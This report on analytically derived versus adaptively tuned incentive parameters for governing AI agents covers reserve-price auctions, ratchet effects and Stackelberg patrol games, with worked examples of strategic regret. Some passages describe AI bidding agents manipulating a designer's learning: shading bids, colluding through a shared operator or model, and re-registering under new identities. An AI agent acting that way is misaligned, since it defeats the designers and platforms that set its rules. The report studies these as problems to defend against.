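# Analytically derived and adaptively tuned incentive parameters for governing AI agents

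## Two ways to set an incentive parameter

An incentive parameter is a number in a set of rules that changes what the participants gain or lose. Examples include the reserve price at an auction, below which the seller will not sell, a transaction fee, a tax rate, a fine, and the probability that an auditor opens a given file. The party that picks the number may be a seller, a regulator, a planning ministry or the company that runs a platform. Economists call this party the principal, the planner or the designer, and this report uses "designer". The participants used to be people and firms, but more and more of them are AI agents, meaning software that pursues a task over many steps, calling tools, making transactions and dealing with other software, without a person approving each move.

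Designers set an incentive parameter in two broad ways. They can derive it analytically, by modelling the participants, computing the value that works best in the model, and proving something about how the participants will then behave. Or they can tune it adaptively, by starting from a guess and adjusting it in response to observed behaviour, using a procedure called a tuning rule. For example, a shopkeeper might cut a price by 5% after every week without a sale. A regular customer who notices has a reason to wait a few weeks before buying. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from participants changing their behaviour in this way to influence the parameter.

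### Mechanisms and honest answers

The derived approach comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts with a desired result and works out the rules that would produce it. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a centre, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the item and who pays what.

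A mechanism is incentive compatible if honesty is each participant's best choice under the stated assumptions. One example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, or the reserve price if that is higher. Someone who values a painting at 10 should bid 10, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. Bidding 12 would only add wins at prices above 10, which lose money, and bidding 8 would miss profitable wins at prices between 8 and 10.

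Many rules that look sensible fail this test. In the Nobel page's example, Erika owns a piano and Peter may want to buy it. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Erika does better by naming more than the piano is worth to her, because she loses only the deals that were barely worth having and gets a better price on the rest. Peter names less than it is worth to him for the same reason. If both valuations are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium with linear strategies they trade only when Peter values the piano at least 0.25 more than Erika does. If she values it at 0.5 and he values it at 0.7, they don't trade, even though both could gain. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation can achieve larger expected gains from trade here. The great attraction of analytical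 derivation is that a theorem can cover every possible rule, including ones nobody has thought of.

### From a constant to a learned controller

In practice, the two approaches are the ends of a range. At one end, the parameter never changes. For example, a seller who believes that buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 can work out that a take-it-or-leave-it price of 5 earns the most, and keep it there permanently. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) takes a similar but far more elaborate approach to AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know.

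The next option is a published formula that maps observations to a parameter, such as a fee that rises by 1% for every 1% of demand above a target. The parameter changes, but anyone can compute its value from the observations. Under periodic re-estimation, the designer refits a model to new data and recomputes the best value. This method can also have proven guarantees. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies a planner that alternates between incentives that probe the agents and incentives that suit its current estimate of them. The paper proves that the estimate converges to the truth and that the planner's average loss relative to a fully informed planner becomes as small as possible in the long run.

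The most adaptive approach replaces the formula with a learned controller that sets the parameter. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), the planner is a trained policy that is given no information in advance about how the agents behave. It infers their hidden traits from their actions and sets incentives to raise their total return, while the agents adapt to the planner and to one another.

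Both ends of this range can be analysed, because a published tuning rule is itself a mechanism that lasts many rounds. Hurwicz's definition does not limit the messages to a single round. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) sets up its problem this way. The seller announces a price-learning algorithm, and the buyer studies it, then chooses the pattern of acceptances and refusals with the highest total payoff over all the rounds. We can ask the same questions about the algorithm as about an auction, including whether honesty is the buyer's best strategy.

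The analysis requires commitment, meaning that the designer can announce a rule and keep to it. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, let the designer commit at the outset to a contract that covers the whole relationship, and note that when agents hold private information, a series of short contracts cannot reproduce the best long one. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, applies the same assumption to AI agents. An agent's conduct today changes the permissions, monitoring and rewards it faces tomorrow, and Tian treats that prospect as an incentive. Depending on the rule, the link from past behaviour to future rules can therefore discipline an agent or tempt it to misbehave.

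### A two-round auction

Basing a reserve price on a bidder's earlier bids can give the bidder a reason to underbid. For example, a bidder with no rivals values an item at 10 in each of two rounds, and pays the reserve price whenever its bid is at least that high. The reserve is 2 in round one and 80% of the bidder's first bid in round two.

If the bidder honestly bids 10, it pays 2 and gains 8 in the first round, then faces a reserve of 8 and gains 2, for a total of 10. If it bids 2.5, it still wins the first round and gains 8, but the second reserve is now 2, so it gains another 8, for a total of 16. Bidding exactly 2 raises the total to 16.4. Honest bidding is never penalized within a single round, but because the first bid sets the second reserve, the honest bidder earns 6 less over both rounds than it would by bidding 2.5.

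The choice between the two approaches affects the seller's revenue. To see how, we can compare the 80% rule with the constant reserve of 5 that the seller derived above, for a bidder whose value is the same in both rounds.

| Seller's revenue over two rounds | Value is 10 | Value is 4 | Average, values spread evenly from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reserve of 5 | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 80% rule, honest bidder | 10 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
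| 80% rule, bidder that plans ahead | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

The tuned price earns more than the constant against an honest bidder, but less than half as much against a bidder that plans ahead. The seller then collects 3.6 whether the item is worth 10 or 4 to the bidder, so the first bid reveals almost nothing about its value. A bidder with a value below 3.6 does best to bid zero, skip round one and take the item free in round two, which lowers the average to 2.3. But how well the constant performs depends on the belief about values used to set it, and if every value is below 5, the item never sells.

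A myopic agent maximises its payoff in the current round only, while a patient agent gives up payoff now to improve the parameters it will face later. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, contrast eBay buyers with firms that buy online advertising space for their clients. An eBay buyer takes part in a few auctions at most and has no reason to think past the current one, whereas the advertising firms meet the same seller billions of times.

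An agent's discount factor measures its patience. It is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. In the auction above, patience hardly matters because the bidder loses nothing by bidding low first. Usually, though, an agent has to give up something now to manipulate later rounds. Suppose a seller posts a price of 6 to a buyer who values the item at 10. In the second round, the seller keeps the price at 6 if the buyer accepted and drops it to 1 if the buyer refused. Accepting twice is worth 4 plus 4 times the discount factor, while refusing first and then accepting at 1 is worth 9 times the discount factor. Refusing first is therefore better only for a buyer with a discount factor above 0.8, which is why delaying the reward for manipulation can be a defence.

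Tuning rules are usually judged by regret, the total payoff lost compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 but refuses every price above 1. A seller who takes in 95 over 100 rounds has a regret of only 5, because given those refusals the best fixed price was 1, which would have earned 100. Amin and colleagues point out that this manipulation works on any low-regret algorithm, and that it works faster the lower the algorithm's regret. They therefore measure *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's earnings with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. Here that benchmark is 1,000, so the strategic regret is 905. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (2018) splits such a loss into two parts. In this example, 900 comes from the buyer's misreporting and 5 from the seller's imperfect learning, and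 better learning can reduce only the second part.

### The case against each

A derived parameter can rest on a model that was wrong from the start or has become outdated, and a patient participant can steer a tuned parameter toward a value they prefer. Economists described both problems decades before AI agents existed, in three arguments that recur throughout this subject.

Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* made the argument now known as the Lucas critique. The argument is that an economic model consists of people's best decision rules, and these rules change when policy changes, so any change in policy changes the model. His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, sellers produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected. While average inflation holds steady, inflation and output are reliably linked in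 the data. But if a government tries to exploit this link by permanently raising inflation, sellers come to expect the new rate and output returns to its earlier level.

Lucas's argument counts against derived constants whose models were estimated from data gathered under the old rules. Testing such a constant in a simulation does not help if the simulated participants follow fixed habits. *ADAGE* (2025), a framework for simulations in which both agents and rules adapt, starts from this objection. Frequent refitting does not solve the problem either. Lucas granted that forecasters who kept adjusting their estimates did well over the next few quarters, but he argued that this was no evidence about what a new policy would do. He recommended announcing rules that are widely understood, because only then can an outsider predict how people will respond, though he said he had no proof that rules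 give better results than judgement.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats the standard reply that the public may take a long time to notice a policy change if it is small enough, and the old estimates will remain usable in the meantime. That assumption is reasonable for households but looks weaker for AI agents, which, as Tshilidzi Marwala observes in the United Nations University's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* (2026), run non-stop, learn quickly and explore every incentive in a system.

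The ratchet effect is the classic objection to tuning. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance to set future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning". A factory that beats its target this year gets a harder one next year, so its manager weighs the bonus now against harder targets later. Weitzman studied an explicit feedback formula. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought it more realistic that planners revise the scheme as they see fit, and modelled a firm of high or low productivity over two periods. A productive firm earns more if the planner thinks it is more likely to be unproductive, so it has reason to hold back. The planner may have to pay extra in the first period to get the firm to reveal its productivity. Tirole and Laffont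 (1988) studied the same problem with an agent who may also quit between periods.

Competition can reduce holding back. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory labour market without competition, which nearly vanished once they introduced it. The ratchet effect also doesn't mean that fixed parameters are always better. Freixas and colleagues cite a result by Holmström that the target revisions in one Soviet scheme generally did better than fixed targets, provided the planner committed to the revision procedure in advance.

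That proviso is the subject of the third argument, rules versus discretion. Discretion means choosing whatever is best at each moment. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can turn out worse than following a rule, even for a well-informed government with the right goals. Until then, as Fischer (1988) recounts, discretion seemed better than any rule, since a policymaker with discretion could always do what a good rule would have prescribed. Suppose nobody should live on a certain flood plain, and nobody would if the government were certain never to build dams there. Everyone knows that once houses are there, building dams will be the best thing to do, so people build the houses and the government then builds the dams. A government that chooses the best policy at that point ignores how the expectation of dams affected people's earlier decisions to build.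 A government that commits to a binding rule in advance can take that effect into account.

Kydland and Prescott also studied what happens when policymakers repeatedly re-estimate their model and change policy as behaviour shifts in response. In some of their economies, this process never settled, and the attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable. In most, it settled on a policy that was the best available at every step but worse than one the government could have committed to at the start. A published tuning formula counts as a rule in this argument if the designer keeps to it, however often the parameter changes.

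## Reserve prices learned from the bidders who will pay them

Reserve prices are useful for comparing the two approaches because they can be derived exactly from theory, and sellers of online advertising routinely set them from past bids. Much of this advertising is sold through ad exchanges, which auction the space on a web page as the page loads, and the same bidders return thousands of times a day.

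### The reserve a seller can calculate

In 1961, William Vickrey analysed the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is larger. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do.

The reserve itself involves a trade-off. Let F(v) be the probability that a bidder's value is below v, and f(v) the density of values at v. Suppose there are n bidders with independent values and the seller raises the reserve r by a tiny amount d. The seller earns d more whenever exactly one bidder is above the reserve, which adds n F(r)^(n−1) (1 − F(r)) d on average. It loses a sale worth r whenever the highest value lies between r and r + d, which costs n F(r)^(n−1) f(r) r d. Gain and loss balance when

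r − (1 − F(r)) / f(r) = 0.

The number of bidders cancels out, so the best reserve is the same for two bidders as for twenty. With v in place of r, the expression on the left is the virtual value of a bidder with value v. It equals v minus a deduction for what the seller must leave to bidders with higher values, who could pretend their value was v. Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that a second-price auction with this reserve earns at least as much as any other way of selling the item, provided the bidders' values are independent draws from one distribution and the virtual value rises with the value. Distributions that meet this last condition, including the uniform and normal, are called regular.

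For values spread evenly between 0 and 100, the virtual value is 2v − 100, so the reserve is 50. With two bidders and no reserve, the seller earns the lower of the two values, which averages 33.3. With the reserve, exactly one bidder's value is above 50 half the time, and that bidder pays 50. Both values are above 50 a quarter of the time, and the winner then pays 66.7 on average. The seller's average revenue is therefore 25 + 16.7, or 41.7, which is 25% more than without the reserve. In the remaining quarter of auctions, both values are below 50 and the item goes unsold even though somebody wanted it.

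Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, proved that if the seller knows the distribution F and it is regular, the best mechanism uses this same reserve in every round, however many rounds there are. No rule that reacts to bids can earn more. Tuning can only be worth its risks when the seller doesn't know F.

### Estimating the distribution from past bids

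In practice the seller doesn't know F, and the obvious way to estimate it is from past bids. Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz (2023) tried this at Yahoo, where advertisers bid on keywords to place advertisements beside search results. They estimated the distribution of values from earlier bids, computed reserves for individual keywords using a version of Myerson's theory adapted to auctions with several ad positions, and used those reserves in live auctions. In *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, they report that revenue rose substantially afterwards, as the theory predicts. In a later experiment at a large publisher, described in *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, reserves raised revenue by 35% compared with having none.

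These are good results for derived reserves, but they leave the strategic problem mostly open. Yahoo's advertisers had a reason to bid low if they expected their bids to feed the next estimate. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh recount that the experimenters responded by leaving the highest bid in each auction out of the estimate, but did not formally analyse how this affected incentives. Leaving it out removes the winner's direct influence, but the runner-up's bid still counts, and a firm that wins on one keyword may well be the runner-up on another. Another common fix pools many keywords so that each advertiser has little weight in the total, but the resulting reserve may fit none of the keywords well. A rise in revenue after new reserves are introduced shows how bidders respond to those reserves, not how they respond to the procedure that will set the next ones. There is some evidence that strategic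 bidding is a real problem, since Amin and colleagues cite an earlier study of search advertising that found it lowered the seller's revenue.

Even when bidders are honest, past bids don't show the values below the old reserve, because bidders who cannot meet it don't bid. In *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids*, Marla, Xu and Zhou (2026) construct two distributions that are identical above a past reserve of 1 and have the same number of bidders below it. The best reserve is 2/3 for one and 1/2 for the other, and no amount of data collected at a reserve of 1 can show which distribution is the true one. They derive the reserve that minimises the worst possible loss, assuming that the hazard rate (the relative rate at which demand falls as the price rises) never decreases. Whenever the data don't determine the best reserve, the one they derive is strictly below the old reserve.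 On eBay auctions of Palm Pilots, reusing the old opening bid lost up to 54% of the best achievable revenue.

A seller who can keep experimenting can easily lower the reserve now and then to see who bids, which is a strong practical argument for tuning. But bidders' responses then determine their own future prices.

### How a patient buyer defeats the seller's learning

*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, by Zhiyi Huang, Jinyan Liu and Xiangning Wang, gives an example of how bidders can drive down a price learned from their bids. Each day, a seller offers one item to a single bidder drawn from a large pool, at a price between 0 and 1. The price starts at 0.5, and each later day's price is the fixed price that would have earned the most from all the bids so far. A bidder whose value is below today's price will lose anyway, so it can bid zero to lower later prices without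 giving anything up. A bidder whose value is above today's price can bid exactly that price, still win, and hide how much more it would have paid. If bidders do this, the price may drift towards zero.

This rule is easy to fool, but Amin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the seller's loss that applies to every pricing algorithm. Their buyer faces a posted price in each round, which is equivalent to a second-price auction with a reserve and only one bidder. They define the buyer's horizon as the sum of its discount factors over all rounds. For any algorithm, there is a buyer against whom the seller's strategic regret is at least one twelfth of the horizon, with the highest possible value scaled to 1. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.99 per round has a horizon of about 100, so the bound is about 8, which is trivial over a million rounds. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, the horizon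 is the number of rounds, and the seller loses an average of at least a twelfth of the highest possible value per round, however many rounds there are.

The proof reduces the repeated sale to a single sale. For any pricing algorithm, the buyer in the single sale states its value, and the seller simulates the algorithm against a buyer that has the stated value and plays perfectly. The seller then picks one simulated round at random, weighted by the discount factors, and carries out its outcome. Stating the true value is the buyer's best choice, because the simulated buyer already follows the best strategy for that value. The algorithm therefore can earn no more per discounted round than some single sale in which the buyer reports its value truthfully.

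Honest one-off sales also have a limit. Whatever the seller does, it loses at least 1/12 on either a buyer whose value is 0.5 or a buyer whose value is 1. To lose less than 1/12 on the first buyer, it must sell with probability above 5/6 to anyone who claims a value of 0.5, at an average price of at most 0.5. The second buyer can then make the same claim and keep more than 5/12, so the seller loses at least that much on this buyer.

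The seller can still learn under the theorem. If it drew every price at random and ignored the buyer's answers when setting prices, a patient buyer would have no reason to lie, and the seller would soon know the distribution of values very well. But it couldn't use that knowledge on that buyer. Against a fully patient buyer, however much data the seller collects, its guarantee is no better than if it repeated the best one-off sale every round.

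### Small steps

A seller can learn prices more easily when the buyer is less patient. For a buyer whose value never changes, Amin and colleagues propose a simple rule called Monotone. The price starts at the top, falls by a fixed percentage after each refusal, and stays the same after each acceptance. The percentage is smaller when there are more rounds, about 1% for 10,000 rounds and 0.1% for a million.

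By refusing, the buyer gives up a purchase today but makes every later purchase slightly cheaper. For a buyer with a value of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, the best plan depends on how much each refusal lowers the price. If the price falls by 1% each time, the buyer should refuse until it reaches about 25. If it falls by 0.1%, the buyer should accept at about 45. Smaller steps therefore make the buyer respond more honestly, but the seller sells nothing for the first several hundred rounds. The regret of this rule grows at most in proportion to the buyer's horizon times the square root of the number of rounds.

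When the buyer's value varies from round to round, the seller can use a rule called Phased, which alternates between periods of trying every price and periods of charging the one that did best. The buyer can influence prices only during the trials, and the more trial rounds there are, the more purchases it must give up to keep misrepresenting its value. If the horizon is the fourth root of the number of rounds, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

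All of this depends on the bidders being impatient. Amin and colleagues attribute that impatience to the goods. An advertisement for a film is worth little long after the film's release, and someone who looked at a pair of shoes yesterday is worth more to the shoe shop today than next month. This describes a single campaign well, but a bidding agent that serves thousands of campaigns always has another product to advertise, and it can use what it learns this month about extracting concessions from the seller for its next client. Its effective discount factor could therefore be very close to 1, even though each advertisement soon loses its value.

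### Penalties for refusing

A seller can achieve much lower regret by punishing refusals. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) begins with a search procedure for one buyer with a fixed value between 0 and 1. The search runs in phases, with price steps of 1/2, then 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each the square of the one before. Within a phase, the seller starts from the last price the buyer accepted and raises it one step at a time until the buyer refuses. As a penalty, the seller then sets the price to 1 for a long run of offers. After that, the seller returns to the last accepted price, holds it for a while, and starts the next phase with finer steps.

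The penalty makes even a dishonest refusal informative. After refusing, the buyer goes without the item until the penalty ends, and the price never drops below what the buyer has already accepted. If the buyer valued the item far above the refused price, it would lose more by waiting than it could gain from a lower price. A refusal therefore shows that the buyer's value is less than one step above the refused price.

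The steps shrink so quickly that the number of phases grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Squaring the number of rounds adds one phase. This rate is the best possible for a single buyer.

Rivals complicate the argument because a bidder who accepts a price may still lose to someone else, and so can no longer predict what accepting is worth. Drutsa avoids this problem by giving only one bidder a real reserve in each round. All the others face a reserve so high that accepting it even once would cost them more than any future benefit. The seller takes the bidders in turn and drops any bidder whose value is provably below another's.

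The seller must know an upper limit on the bidders' discount factors, and the length of the penalty depends on it. The guarantee is very sensitive to this limit, as Drutsa's formula shows for ten bidders and a million rounds.

| Upper limit on discount factors | Penalty offers after each refusal | Largest possible loss, as a share of the highest bidder's total value (taken as 1 per round) |
|---|---|---|
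| 0.9 | 28 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 527 | 5.8% |
| 0.999 | 7,597 | 82% |

At a discount factor of 0.999, the guarantee is so weak that it is nearly useless. Yet such a bidder still cares only 37% as much about a sale a thousand rounds away as about one today, and for software that bids many times a second, a thousand rounds may be a few minutes. If the true discount factor is above the assumed limit, the theorem doesn't apply, and the seller may misinterpret a refusal.

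Commitment costs the seller revenue here too. During the penalty, the seller turns away a buyer who would pay the old price, and it would earn more at that moment by relenting. If bidders expect it to relent, the threat stops working.

The assumption that a bidder's value is fixed looks the hardest to keep for AI bidders. If a bidder accepts 0.6 and its operator then cuts its budget or changes its instructions, the item might now be worth only 0.4 to it. The price can never go below 0.6 again, so the seller has lost the customer for good. The search also assumes that a bidder can't come back under a new identity. A bidder paying 0.88 could open a new account and start again at an offer of 0.5, which is easy for software unless the platform checks who is behind each account.

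### Limiting what one bid can change

Huang and colleagues drop the assumption of a fixed value and let different bidders arrive on different days. They aim for bids that are close to the truth rather than trying to make honesty exactly optimal. This is enough because small errors in the bids cause only small losses in revenue.

In the example above, a bidder lost nothing by lying, and the lie had a large effect. The mechanism changes both. The seller restricts itself to prices on a grid with spacing α, such as 0.05, 0.10, 0.15. With probability α each day, it ignores its data and picks a price from the grid at random. If that price falls between a bidder's value and its false bid, the bidder either misses a purchase it would have gained from or pays more than the item is worth to it. A bidder whose bid is more than 2α from its true value loses at least α³/2 on average that day.

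The seller adds random noise to its records to limit how much a bid affects later prices. It keeps a running total of what each price on the grid would have earned, and usually charges the price with the highest noisy total. To build these totals, the seller stores noisy subtotals for blocks of days and adds a few of them together. The total for day 14, for example, combines days 1 to 8, 9 to 12, and 13 to 14. Each bid enters only a few blocks, so modest noise is enough to hide it. Adding fresh noise to each day's total would take much more, because a bid enters every total from the day it is made. The paper takes this method from differential privacy, a branch of computer science that studies how to limit what anyone can infer about a single record from published results.

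Privacy guarantees compare two data sets that differ in one entry, but a bidder that changes today's bid will also see different prices tomorrow and change its later bids in response. The guarantee therefore does not directly cover the whole sequence of bids, so the paper's proof applies it to the noisy subtotals immediately after today's bid. Everything later, including the bidder's own plans, responds to those subtotals, which barely depend on today's bid. The future gain from any lie is therefore small, and with enough noise it is less than α³/2, so no bidder bids more than 2α away from its value.

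This works if bidders are impatient or if the market is large enough that no bidder takes part in more than a tiny fraction of the rounds. The regret grows as the number of rounds to the power 3/4, which is much faster than Drutsa's. Leaving out constants and logarithms, if the most frequent bidder appears in one round out of 10,000, the seller loses about 10% of the highest possible price per round, and halving that loss takes a market sixteen times larger. With several bidders at once, the seller must also hide each bid from the other bidders in the same round, which requires many identical items. For 100 bidders and α = 0.1, the seller needs around 10,000 items per round, again leaving out constants. That is plausible for ad impressions or computing time, but not for paintings.

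Both versions require that bidders learn nothing about rounds they sit out. AI agents could violate this condition without intending to cheat if copies of one agent work for different clients and write to a common log, or if a vendor trains its next model on all their records. The large-market condition is already doubtful in advertising because of the intermediaries that Nedelec and colleagues describe. Under the theorem, a thousand small advertisers that use the same bidding system count as one very large bidder.

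### Setting each reserve from the other bidders' data

*Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2021) shows that buyers bid low when a seller updates one common reserve from past bids. With at least two buyers, the seller can instead base each buyer's reserve on the other buyers' past bids, so that no buyer can lower its own reserve with its bids. Revenue then comes close to the optimum without random prices or penalty rounds.

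Suppose A's bids set B's reserve, and the seller removes every bidder below its personal reserve before comparing the rest. A then has a reason to bid too high, because this raises B's reserve and can remove B from the auction. The incentive disappears if only the highest bidder overall can win and the item stays unsold when that bidder misses its reserve. A must then outbid B to win, whatever B's reserve is.

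The method needs bidders who resemble one another, so that B's bids are informative about A's value. It also needs at least two bidders, and Amin and colleagues note that a considerable share of ad exchange auctions have just one. Most importantly, the bidders must act separately. If one operator controls both A and B, each can bid low to cut the other's reserve, which removes the protection. The same may happen without any agreement if A and B run on the same model and that model has learned to bid low. Of the repairs, this seems the least burdensome where there is real competition and the most fragile where many bidders share an operator or a model.

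Competition also makes a cruder rule work. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014) consider a seller who doesn't know whether an item is valuable or ordinary, while the bidders do. The reserve starts low and rises permanently the first time anyone bids above a preset threshold. A bidder gains little by staying under the threshold when a rival is likely to cross it anyway. In numerical examples, the rule earned up to 23% more than the best constant reserve, and honest bidding was close to optimal for everyone. The gain is small if the two types of item attract similar bids.

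### Bidders that learn by trial and error

The repairs so far protect a learning seller from bidders that work out their best strategy in advance. Many automated bidders instead learn from experience, and the seller may exploit them. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for low-regret bidding algorithms that a strategic auctioneer cannot exploit. As such algorithms spread, a seller can't assume its bidders are naive.

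Learning bidders also undermine the calculated reserve. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) studies two bidders with uniformly distributed values who favour whichever bids have earned them the most so far. Myerson's theorem no longer holds for these bidders, because no second-price auction with a reserve maximises revenue. Suppose one bidder's value is 80 and the other's is 60, and the first has learned to bid close to 80. The second loses whether it bids 55 or 60, so its experience gives it no reason to raise its bid to 60. The winner pays the second bidder's bid, so the seller loses revenue if that bid stays at 55. A reserve of 50 doesn't help, because both bids already exceed it.

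## Learning from an agent that plans ahead

A seller in an auction can usually learn about one bidder from the others, but a designer facing a single long-lived opponent has to learn from the party it wants to influence. A security firm planning patrols against one gang of thieves is in this position, and so is a wholesaler setting a price for its only customer. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) presents a general method for such cases that works by making the designer slow to react.

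### Patrols as a Stackelberg game

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to an action, and the other sees it and responds. The Stackelberg value is the most the first mover can earn per round when the other side responds in its own best interest. For example, a guard splits each night between two warehouses, and a thief who knows the split picks one to rob. The thief gains 1 from robbing warehouse A unguarded, 0.5 from robbing B unguarded, and nothing if the guard is there. If the guard spends two thirds of the time at A, the thief expects 1/3 from either warehouse. Under any other split, the thief could expect more than 1/3 from one of them, so this split minimizes the thief's gain.

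A guard who doesn't know what the warehouses are worth to the thief can learn from the robberies. Suppose the guard splits cover evenly at first, and the thief expects to gain 0.5 from robbing A and 0.25 from robbing B. A myopic thief robs A, and the guard can conclude that A needs at least half the cover. A patient thief might rob B instead. The thief gives up 0.25 tonight, but a guard who assumes the thief is myopic will move cover from A to B, and the thief can then rob A more profitably for many nights.

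Haghtalab and colleagues judge the guard by strategic regret, as Amin and colleagues judged the seller. Their thief likewise knows the learning algorithm and maximises its discounted payoff.

### Reacting late

The remedy is for the guard to ignore each robbery for D rounds. A misleading robbery tonight then cannot change the guard's behaviour until D nights from now. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the thief's discount factor is g, everything it could gain from then on is worth at most

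g^D + g^(D+1) + g^(D+2) + … = g^D / (1 − g).

If the thief would lose more than this tonight by misleading the guard, it does better by robbing its best target. The guard needs the following delays to keep the bound at or below 0.05.

| Discount factor | Horizon in rounds, 1/(1 − g) | Bound if the guard reacts the next night | Delay that brings the bound down to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 51 rounds |
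| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 757 rounds |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 9,899 rounds |

With the right delay, the thief in the example would no longer give up 0.25 to mislead the guard. The delay has to be several times the thief's horizon, because the thief adds up small gains over all later rounds. The required delay grows slightly faster than the horizon, roughly as the horizon times its logarithm.

This defence requires commitment, as do the penalties in Drutsa's auctions. The guard must keep the old split for 757 nights, even when last night's robbery suggests a better one. If the thief expects the guard to change it after a bad week, the effective delay is a week.

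### Tolerating slightly wrong answers

Delay makes large lies unprofitable, but small ones may still be worthwhile. Suppose the guard is at A 65% of the time. The thief expects to gain 0.35 at A and 0.325 at B, so it gives up only 0.025 by robbing B. A learner that took this robbery at face value would wrongly conclude that B needs at least 35% of the cover, when the best split gives it a third.

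The guard therefore has to leave a margin for error. At either warehouse, each extra percentage point of cover lowers the thief's payoff by at least 0.005, so a lie that lowers the thief's payoff by at most 0.05 can mislead the guard by at most ten percentage points. The guard concludes only that B needs at least 25% of the cover, which is true.

With many targets, the guard keeps a lower limit like this for each one and tries the split at the centre of those still possible. Each robbery raises one of the limits and usually rules out a sizeable share of the remaining splits. The method relies on a theorem that, among the splits that waste no cover on targets the thief would ignore, the best one for the guard is also the worst one for the thief, however much the guard cares about each target. The guard can therefore look for the split that hurts the thief most. Earlier methods searched separately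 for the best split for each target, and the number of trials they needed grew with the cube of the number of targets, whereas with this method it grows almost in proportion to the number of targets.

At the best split, the thief is indifferent between several targets, but the guard may care a great deal which one the thief picks. The guard therefore finishes by removing a little cover from whichever of these targets would hurt the guard least if robbed, so that the thief strictly prefers it.

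### Batches

The simplest way to build in a delay of 51 rounds is to run 51 copies of a learning algorithm in rotation. Each copy acts once every 51 rounds, so it always has its previous answer before it acts again. But each copy learns from scratch, so the guard has to learn the same things 51 times.

Haghtalab and colleagues do better by grouping rounds into batches. In each batch, the guard spends one round on a test, uses the best split found so far in all the others, and updates once at the end. The guard loses a lot in the waiting rounds at first, when the best known split is poor, but soon loses little. Leaving out smaller factors, the regret for n targets grows as n times the sum of the thief's horizon and the logarithm of the number of rounds. The thief's patience therefore adds an amount of regret that barely grows with time, whereas rotating copies would multiply the whole regret.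 The researchers call such algorithms "minimally reactive", meaning that they respond to each observation as little as they can while still learning efficiently.

Batching also works for prices. To learn a buyer's fixed value between 0 and 1, the seller offers a price halfway between its current lower and upper limits. If the buyer refuses, the seller lowers the upper limit by a quarter of the interval, which keeps it above the refused price. If the buyer accepts, the seller raises the lower limit by the same amount. An ordinary binary search would remove half the interval each time. Locating the value to within 0.05 takes 11 questions, compared with 5 for a buyer known to be honest.

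Between questions, the seller charges a price that it already knows the buyer will pay, which at the start can only be zero. For a buyer with a discount factor of 0.99, the algorithm gives the item away for about 1,200 rounds, interrupted by two questions. The lost revenue is trivial over a million rounds but severe over two thousand, because the item is then free for more than half of them.

The regret of this search grows as the logarithm of the number of rounds plus the horizon times the logarithm of the horizon. Amin and colleagues proved that a loss proportional to the horizon is unavoidable, so little improvement is possible. If the buyer's value varies from round to round, the seller can rotate through a grid of prices, about 32 of them for a million rounds, and drop each one when it is clearly worse than another. Late answers only make the seller try bad prices a few extra times.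 The regret is then roughly the horizon plus the square root of the number of rounds.

### When the designer doesn't know how patient the agent is

Each of these algorithms needs the discount factor to set its delay. If the guard doesn't know the discount factor, Haghtalab and colleagues run several copies of the search with delays of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, up to the total number of rounds. A million rounds require 20 copies. If the thief is patient enough that the search needs a delay of 757 rounds, the copies with delays of 512 or less may give misleading results, but those with delays of 1,024 or more are reliable.

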